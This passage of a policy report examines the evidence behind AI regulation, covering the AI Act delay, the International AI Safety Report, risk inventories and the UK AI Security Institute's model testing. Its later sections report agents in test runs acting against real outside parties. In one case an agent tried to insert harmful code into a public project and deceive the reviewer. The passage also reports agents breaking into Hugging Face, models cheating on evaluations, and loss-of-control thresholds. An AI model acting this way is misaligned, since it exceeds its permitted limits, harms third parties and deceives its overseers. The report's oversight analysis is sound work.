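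The new timetable leaves providers some time to use harmonised standards before the rules apply. The Commission took 94 days to turn EN 18286 from an adopted standard into a harmonised one. At that pace, a standard adopted on 31 December 2026, the last day of CEN and CENELEC's target period, would become harmonised in early April 2027, about eight months before the rules apply. The Commission's guidance could leave providers less time. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are due by 1 August 2027. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which includes a voluntary template, is due by 2 September, three months before providers need the template.

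The amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, and the binding date remained 2 August 2026 throughout. Digital Policy Alert records that the Council settled its position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, and political agreement followed in May. A cautious company therefore had to keep preparing for the August date until a few months beforehand, and arguably until the last week of July.

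### Arguments over the delay

The European Commission based its case for the delay on cost. It argued in the explanatory text to its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that late standards, guidance and national authorities "risk significantly increasing the compliance costs for businesses and public authorities". It estimated that the whole package, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million. The European Parliament and Council agreed, writing in the recitals of their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that the late preparation had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

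So little was ready that there was a strong case for some delay, but the case for delaying every high-risk requirement by the same 16 months is weaker. Some duties need no technical standard, such as the requirement that instructions include the provider's contact details, and legislators could have let those start on time. The Commission could reply that a partial start would have been confusing, and that much of the required documentation describes tests for which companies were still awaiting a method. An impact assessment could have compared a partial start with a full delay, but the Commission did not carry one out, on the grounds that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

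Critics of the November proposal concentrated on its uncertain timing. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that a package meant to simplify the rules "could end up making things more complex". The fixed dates largely answer that objection, but people will still wait longer for protection. CEN-CENELEC, whose standards were late, said they were needed because AI failures or biased decisions "can deeply ruin lives". The Commission expected the proposal to leave the effect on fundamental rights unchanged, because the requirements and the systems they cover would stay the same. That is true once the rules apply, but they won't yet protect a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027.

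The delay also permanently exempts more systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for one of the listed uses that is on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the requirements only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. The adopted text allows a provider to keep selling new units of the same model if it sold at least one before that date and leaves the design unchanged. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 can therefore avoid rules that would have applied to it under the old timetable. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

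The postponement also gave 16 more months to companies and governments that had done nothing, while those that prepared on time bore the cost early. If they expect another postponement, fewer of them will prepare for December 2027.

### What happens to evidence when the date moves

When a deadline is postponed, evidence that would have been late can arrive in time. Standards finished at the end of 2026 would have missed the original deadline by months, but they are now early for the 2027 one. For evidence that was ready on time, the effect of the delay depends on how long the evidence stays useful.

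Findings about particular models usually go out of date sooner than the methods used to produce them. Risk models also last longer than findings, because the steps by which a biased hiring tool harms an applicant change little from one version to the next. Reporting templates can outlast several generations of models.

A randomised trial in a biology laboratory shows the difference well. It bears on the systemic risks of general-purpose models, whose rules kept their original dates, but few studies report so exactly which models they tested and when. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 used language models and the internet, and the other 76 people used the internet alone. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, the participants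 worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, without an instructor or written protocols. Their five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the language-model group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The language-model group did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that they hindered people, to 2.62.

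The trial was less informative than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result rules out a very large effect of those models on those novices, but not a moderate one.

The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out before the trial ended. The paper appeared in February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By August 2026 the data were more than eleven months old, and by December 2027 they will be more than two years old. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

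Much of the trial will remain useful. Another team could reuse the tasks, the pass marks, the blind judging and the step-by-step measure of progress, which detected effects that the count of completed tasks missed. The internet group's results should also stay relevant for a long time, since they don't depend on any model. Because the trial found that only about one novice in fifteen succeeds without help, the next team can recruit more people or allow more time.

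### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that evidence loses half its value over a fixed period, its half-life. The share left after a delay is then

0.5^(delay ÷ half-life).

For findings about particular models, assume a half-life of 8 months. For methods, risk models and templates, assume 48 months. These figures are invented for illustration. Over the 16-month delay, the findings keep

0.5^(16 ÷ 8) = 0.25, or 25%,

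and the methods keep

0.5^(16 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

A team that had divided its work equally between the two would still have about 52% of the original value. It could recover most of the rest by rerunning its tests on newer models in autumn 2027, if it has set aside the money.

These half-lives are assumed, not measured, and could be wrong. The Hong trial is a single observation, which is not enough to estimate a half-life. A second trial with the same tasks and newer models would show how far the first result had drifted.

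Evidence rarely loses value gradually. A finding may hold for a year and then lose most of its value on the day a much better model comes out. The next release can outdate a finding that models give novices little help. A finding that they help a lot would last longer, because later models will probably be at least as capable, although better safeguards could still reduce the risk.

Eight months may be too short for high-risk systems, because a company can keep selling an unchanged system for years, and findings about it stay relevant while people use it. A test stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it, and it becomes misleading if its questions leak into training data, so 48 months may be too long for methods.

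Legal changes can also make a template or an analysis obsolete. The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Anyone who had prepared compliance templates for AI in machines now has to adapt them to rules that don't yet exist. Schnitzer and colleagues derived a list of 40 AI-specific risk sources from the Act as it stood before the amendment, and they call it a version 0. Three of the entries come from a paragraph on sensitive data that the Commission had proposed to replace, so those need checking against the amended text. Their rules for extracting requirements still work, and another team could apply them to the amended Act.

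## The International AI Safety Report and other inventories of evidence

Officials can allow for outdated evidence only if somebody tracks which findings still hold, how firm they are and what nobody has studied yet. The International AI Safety Report is the largest attempt to do this in AI safety. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. The report grew out of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI.

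### How the report is made

The British government commissioned the report, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, provides the secretariat. A minister appointed the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also sits on the EU's scientific panel. According to a procurement notice, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), he decides the final scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and presents the report to policymakers.

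For the second report, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave a £720,000 contract to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The award notice gives estimated dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Mila was to hire the specialist writers, along with designers, proofreaders and copy-editors. The department held no competition, arguing that the writers had to be accountable to the chair. The sum is roughly a tenth of the €9 million that the European Commission budgeted for its evaluation contractors. A review is cheaper because its writers summarise other people's research rather than run tests, but they depend on what developers, universities and institutes choose to publish.

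More than 100 experts contributed to the second report. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of over 30 writers sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a consolidated draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries on that panel, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

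The nominees give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The report makes no policy recommendations. As a result, the writers don't have to negotiate every sentence, but no government has committed itself to any of the findings.

### Editions timed for summits

Each full edition came out shortly before an AI summit, as did the interim report.

| Edition | Published | Summit it preceded |
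|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First report | January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | None |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None |
| Second report | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, February 2026 |

The second report appeared eight months after Mila's contract was due to start. It covers evidence published before December 2025, about two months before the report came out. Evidence published during those two months could only be included in a later edition.

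The Key Updates are shorter reports on subjects that have changed since the last full edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explained in the first of the two, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), that a year is too long to wait because important changes can happen within months or even weeks. Models released in early 2024 had answered less than 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult expert-level test. By August 2025 the best models answered about 26%. Over roughly the previous year, the length of software task that leading models could complete in half of their attempts had risen from 18 minutes of human work to more than two hours. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the report's leaders recalled that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were still new and of uncertain importance when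 the first report came out. By October millions of people used them every day.

The second update covers safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' defences against prompt injection about half the time. Prompt injection means feeding a model instructions designed to make it ignore its safeguards.

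The same update came out early enough to inform the EU legislators' choice of safeguards in the "nudification" ban. It reported that modified versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, had become the most common tools for making child sexual abuse material with AI. It also reported that researchers had used fewer than 100 training examples to undo attempts to make models "unlearn" harmful abilities. Removing harmful material from the data before training seemed to work better. The legislators' example safeguards are hard to enforce once someone is running a model on their own computer.

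### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report aims to help policymakers with what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Officials who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The UN's scientific panel on AI put the problem more one-sidedly in its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, released days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Because Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, its agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than agreement between two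 separate groups would be.

People disagree about how much evidence a regulation needs, but officials have options between imposing a ban and waiting for more evidence. They can pass a rule with a review date, or require companies to report incidents, which produces some of the missing evidence. A reporting requirement is also easier to repeal than a ban that an industry has reorganised around.

In the second report's chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, a cautious judgement that soon came into question. They defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. They named three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives the system an opportunity.

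Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September the UN panel published a report on AI agents, and Bengio said that all three conditions had come together that summer in a real system. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes the panel's lower threshold, which covered any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The attack may not qualify under the February definition, since people did stop it. The February assessment of current systems needed revisiting within half a year, but its three conditions already gave the panel a way to analyse the attack. The panel produced its report in about two months, which was fast for an international body and possible partly because the subject was narrow.

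### How one chapter grades its evidence

The chapter on biological and chemical weapons is a good test of the report as an inventory, because the evidence is contradictory and the stakes are high. The chapter sets out the evidence, lists changes since the previous edition, and has separate parts on evidence gaps, mitigations and policymakers' choices.

The International AI Safety Report indicates confidence through its wording, without a fixed scale. Its most definite statements are about test scores. AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge, and in one study OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The report is much less definite about whether such knowledge helps anyone build a weapon, since a novice still has to obtain equipment and materials and carry out difficult procedures.

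On that second question, the chapter reports one recent study in which models without safeguards helped substantially more with stand-in tasks than the internet alone. The study comes from Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 4. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few and possibly unrepresentative participants, and newer models soon made them outdated. The chapter concludes that controlled studies and benchmarks "suggest" models give substantially more help than the internet, and that larger studies must confirm this.

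The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came out the same month as the report, after its cut-off for evidence. The trial's inconclusive result doesn't refute the chapter, but it suggests the chapter was right to call for confirmation. That call is more important than the accompanying statement that AI gives "substantial" help.

The part on evidence gaps is specific enough to guide a funder:

- Few studies measure how much AI helps with actual weapons development, because they are expensive and laws and treaties restrict them.
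- Researchers have examined chemical risks less than biological ones.
- Developers and other evaluators report their results in uneven detail or withhold them.
- Most tests examine one tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several.
- Experts disagree over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have the skills.

The list doesn't rank the gaps, estimate the cost of closing them, or link them to any upcoming decision. Someone preparing for a particular milestone would have to add this information.

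The cyberattack chapter comes closer to formal grading. One of its tables shows whether each type of attack increased between 2024 and 2025 and, separately, how much AI is judged to have contributed. For example, attackers turned newly disclosed software flaws into working attacks more quickly, but the table lists AI as a secondary cause. Separating the two judgements helps officials who might otherwise blame AI for every rise in cybercrime.

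### A catalogue of risks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions built the AI Risk Repository, which records risks that others have described in published frameworks and taxonomies. They wanted to deal with inconsistent vocabulary, where people use the same term for different problems and different terms for the same problem. For example, "systemic risk" in the International AI Safety Report means harm from the widespread use of AI, such as job losses, but the term has a different meaning in the AI Act.

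The researchers extract each risk from its source and classify it under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject, such as discrimination, misinformation or malicious use.

The first version, in 2024, listed more than 700 risks. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough single framework missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them. Anyone who prepares for a new law using only one checklist will therefore probably overlook some risks.

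The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database held over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks by late 2025. McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository* reports that the team added nine more frameworks on 4 December. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, an average of 23 per framework. Many of these entries must overlap, since different frameworks describe the same concerns.

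An entry in the repository shows that somebody has described a risk, not that the risk is likely or that anyone has tested for it. A risk that appears in twenty frameworks may only be fashionable. The repository is more useful as an index. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, uses the repository to classify incidents, although software assigns the categories automatically. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that CSET and MIT researchers have mapped more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks. Horizon scanners could compare the two collections to look for risks that appear in many incidents but few laws.

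### An index built from existing tests

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, published in September 2026, is an inventory of test results. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks in the EU's code of practice: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They used the AI Risk Repository to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to one of the four risks. The AI Office's contractors are also adapting public tests, but the index and its data are open to everyone.

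The team ran 18 models through three stages. First, each model answered the items as published. These answers don't count towards the final score, because a model may have seen the questions during training. Next, the team changed the wording, tone or framing of each request, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the request in a simulated workplace, with instructions, documents and an earlier conversation. Higher scores mean safer answers.

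On the published items, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash scored 81 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80, but in the simulated workplaces, Qwen fell to 64 and Sol rose to 88. An official who had relied on the published tests would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

Users of the index can also replace the average with a worst-case score, which counts only a model's least safe answer to each item across the second and third stages. Scores then fall by 14 to 37 points. Part of that fall is arithmetic. Suppose that a model fails one time in ten, at random, and that each item has five versions. Its average is 90, but the share of items on which it never fails is

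0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

The model loses 31 points without any particular weakness. Comparing models with similar averages is more informative. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72, but Llama's worst-case score is 36 and Gemma's is 50, which suggests that Llama's failures are spread over more items.

A slider lets users give weight to a model's general capability, since unsafe behaviour matters more in a model that can do more. If *s* is the safety score, *c* a published measure of capability and *w* the chosen weight, the result is

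s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

With invented figures of *s* = 80 and *w* = 0.5, a model with a capability of 20 keeps its score of 80, while one with a capability of 50 drops to about 63. No experiment can determine the right value of *w*, so it makes sense to show users how much the results depend on it.

For benchmarks without fixed answers, Emmerson and colleagues used two language models to grade responses and compared their grades with those of human raters. The models agreed with the humans nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.78 and 0.79 against 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). However, the grading models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models also received the highest ratings, and the human comparison covered only 95 responses, too few to rule out a modest bias.

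A human rater also compared 96 altered requests with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. The figure was 67% for manipulation requests and half for the paraphrased ones among them, so the manipulation scores are the least trustworthy.

In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. Officials could easily misunderstand its limits too. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 84 on the index and was one of the two models behind the attack on Hugging Face. Its score is compatible with the attack because OpenAI was running the model in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and the index grades answers from one model at a time. The index can't show what hundreds of agents will do together with access to real networks.

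### Certifying and combining evidence

Some AI policy specialists object that their field has no settled way to decide whether a study is credible or to combine studies that disagree. They contrast this with health policy, where reviewers can use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The UN panel made a related complaint, calling methods for evaluating AI "underdeveloped", according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

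Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent, imprecise or only indirectly relevant, or if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for example when the effect is very large. Reviewers who disagree about a rating have to say which step they disagree on.

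The three inventories meet only part of that standard.

| Inventory | What it records | How it shows strength of evidence | What it shows about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Findings on risks and safeguards | Careful wording, no common scale | A list in each chapter |
| AI Risk Repository | Risks described in published frameworks | No rating | Risks that a framework or law omits |
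| Systemic Risk Index | Model scores on public benchmarks | Results under changed conditions, checks on graders | Missing results and known limits |

The International AI Safety Report does the most to combine evidence, and its several rounds of review offer some protection against weak studies. But readers can't tell whether "suggests" means the same thing in every chapter. The index discloses more of its method but covers only what benchmarks can measure.

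Applying GRADE to AI would be possible but awkward. For example, on the question of whether the models of late 2026 help novices to produce a virus, evidence from the trial by Hong and colleagues would start at high because the trial is randomised. It would lose one level for imprecision, because so few people succeeded in either group, and at least one more for indirectness, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and performed harmless stand-in tasks. The final rating would be low or very low.

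Most evidence about new models would get a low GRADE rating, because the studies nearly always tested older models. An AI version of GRADE would need to separate studies that were always weak from good ones that are now out of date, perhaps by dating each rating and naming the models it covers. Officials could then see when to rerun a test and when to commission a better one.

Officials could still act on evidence that receives a low rating. GRADE separates the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, and its guidance allows a strong recommendation on weak evidence in some cases, such as when a patient's life is at risk. Officials facing the evidence dilemma could likewise admit that the evidence on biological weapons is weak and still require safeguards because a mistake could kill many people.

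### Official uses of the report

Government endorsements of the International AI Safety Report are easier to find than decisions that depended on it. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition. PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said the findings would inform discussions at the New Delhi summit, which is a statement of intent. The Australian government republished the first Key Update on its website (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025) and named its representative on the advisory panel. This gave Australian officials access to the evidence but doesn't show what they did with it.

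Clearer proof of influence would be a law, official guideline or summit text that cites the report as the reason for a particular choice. The forewords, the press release and the Australian page mention no such text. The report may still have had influence, because officials often use a review to brief a minister without citing it in the final document. Its influence is also hard to trace because it makes no recommendations to compare with what governments adopted. A few months after each edition, the secretariat could ask the governments on the panel which passages they had used and for which decisions.

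## The UK AI Security Institute's standing capacity to test models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, but it is better known for testing models itself. It is the most complete example so far of standing rapid-response capacity in AI safety.

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

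### What the institute keeps ready

The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to a progress report listed on its blog. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026), the science ministry that then ran it. That is over two and a half times the size of the European AI Office's safety team. The institute had by then tested more than 30 advanced models.

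The clearest indication of the institute's annual budget is a comparison with its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That puts the British figure at around $80 million. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At $1.30 to the pound, that equals almost two years of the existing budget.

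DSIT also reported that the institute has access agreements with the major developers. The institute often receives models before release, and because developers treat it as a trusted tester, it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A test with the filters on measures the model and its safeguards together, so officials need a test with the filters off to learn what a thief or a careless employee could do with the model.

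The institute has two sets of tests for cyber risks. One contains short, self-contained tasks, each of which requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The other contains cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack. The institute also runs tests in chemistry, biology, persuasion and other fields. Its evaluation software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since April 2024.

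People outside the institute do some of the work. The institute has offered bounties for new evaluations, paid the research group Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research, and worked with the security firm Irregular to study how a larger computing budget changes test results. In December 2025 it published the first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research. Officials can use such a report to see whether a new score is unusual.

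In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (government fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*). Lord Tarassenko, quoted by Computer Weekly, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and wanted assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

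### Working to the release of models

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's 2 August 2026 date. In July 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's September update on AI listed no bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), described the institute's role as building an evidence base for government decisions, but did not tie this work to any particular decision.

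The institute's publications mostly follow model releases rather than regulatory dates. In 2026 it published results on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, generally within weeks of each model's release. No title on its blog up to late October names a bill or an act of Parliament. A few posts follow diplomatic dates. In February, for example, a post about an international network of testing bodies looked ahead to the New Delhi summit.

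A model release is harder to prepare for than a date set by law, because the developer chooses the release date and can change it. Early access partly solves this, since a developer that shares an unreleased model also gives notice that a release is coming.

The institute is now also due to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants an agreement on AI at the leaders' summit that November.

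### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI published its test results within a week, and *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed them on 14 April. The tests may have taken longer than a week, since the institute had the model before the announcement.

The main result came from a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to complete the attack. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

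Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60%. They were enough for a government that wanted to know whether any model could do this at all.

The institute could answer quickly because it had already built the range and run seven older models on it. Without those runs, officials would have had no earlier results to compare with the figure of 22 steps.

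The simulated network was an easier target than most real networks. It had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's office network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

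In May the institute reported on a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With samples this small, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had finished that range before. The earlier finding that Mythos Preview could not finish it was out of date after about a month, even though no new model had been released. Anyone who cites such a result therefore needs to give the model's version as well as its name.

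### The runs of July 2026

An accident in the institute's own laboratory tested its speed a second time. Staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' filters and given the models internet access to download tools.

On the morning of 28 July, the security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team then found that agents in 10 of the runs had acted against real people and organisations outside the test, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

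| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First unsanctioned actions, 25 July | Alert, 28 July | About 3 days |
| Alert | All runs stopped and the machines isolated | Within 1 hour |
| Alert | Public report, 4 August | 7 days |
| Alert | Published results on similar behaviour by GPT-6 Astra in simulations, 28 September | 62 days |

Nobody noticed the incident for up to three days, but the response was fast after that. The alert came from general network security because the institute had no system for monitoring evaluations as they ran.

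Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable estimates of how often the two models misbehave in general. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In several runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

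AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had reason to reconsider, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July and AISI itself had reported on 21 July that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Safe testing procedures, like test results, go out of date as models improve, so an institute that stands ready to test has to keep checking both.

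The institute has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It also arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, to review the incident independently, though the two were still settling the scope in August. The October Budget created a separate National Agentic Security Unit with £40 million to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

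### The cyber trend as a forecast

The institute also tries to anticipate future capabilities, mainly by using the time horizon, which describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Task length is the time a human expert needs. For the suite of short cyber tasks, staff timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025.

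The time-horizon tests limit each model to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task, so that results stay comparable over the years. The cyber ranges allow 100 million. The time horizon therefore understates what a well-funded attacker could get from a model, and it applies only to tasks like those in the suite.

Staff then fit an exponential curve to the best models of each period. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

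2^(*t* ÷ *d*).

The institute estimated *d* at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could not tell whether the two models' results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

The difference between 8 and 4.7 months sounds modest, but it compounds.

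| Months ahead | Growth if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 | 8 times | 34 times |
| 36 | 23 times | 202 times |

Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon allows a rough check of the forecasts. Growing from there to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would have taken 39 months at the November rate, until about the end of 2028, and 23 months at the February rate, until late summer 2027. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been slightly off the trend line, but neither is likely to explain a gap of more than a year.

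As horizon scanning, the estimates were right about the direction but badly wrong about the pace. The institute described the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. It had also checked how much the February estimate depended on any one model, and leaving out each in turn kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That narrow range shows only that the past models were consistent with each other. It gives planners little assurance about later models, and the next two broke the trend.

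The February estimate was also internal. Outside readers seem to have learned in May both that it existed and that it no longer held. A rough figure in February would have been more useful to planners elsewhere in government or in companies.

The suite is now too easy for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token cap these models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. It can tell that models have passed the old trend but not by how much. The institute is building harder ranges with active defences, and the July runs were partly a trial of a new range. Ideally the replacement would have been ready before the old suite became too easy.

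AISI also lowered its estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but in July 2026 it put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Developers can restrict who uses a closed model, but they lose that control once a comparable model is available to download. Governments therefore have less time to prepare than they had a year earlier.

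The miss is a reason not to rely on a single doubling time when planning two or three years ahead, for example for the AI Act's high-risk date of December 2027. It is safer to tie some actions to test results, for instance by agreeing now what the government will do when a model first completes an attack on a defended network. Such a plan works whether that happens in six months or three years, provided somebody keeps running the test.

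### Who used the findings

The most prominent use came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited a letter from the institute's two directors before the Liaison Committee, the group of MPs that questions prime ministers. Burnham had asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, which became de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham used the letter to argue for an international agreement and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

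A head of government cited the institute's assessment as a reason for his proposal, which is firmer evidence of influence than the forewords to the International AI Safety Report. However, he relied on the directors' overall judgement, and no single test could have answered his question.

Others have put the test results to more practical use. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity authority, works with the institute and publishes advice for businesses. After the July incident, the software platform GitHub helped remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. In a statement reproduced by longform.social, Narayan cited the institute's tests when he warned that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected". Willison read the Mythos evaluation as independent support for Anthropic's claims about the model, which customers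 would otherwise have had to take on trust.

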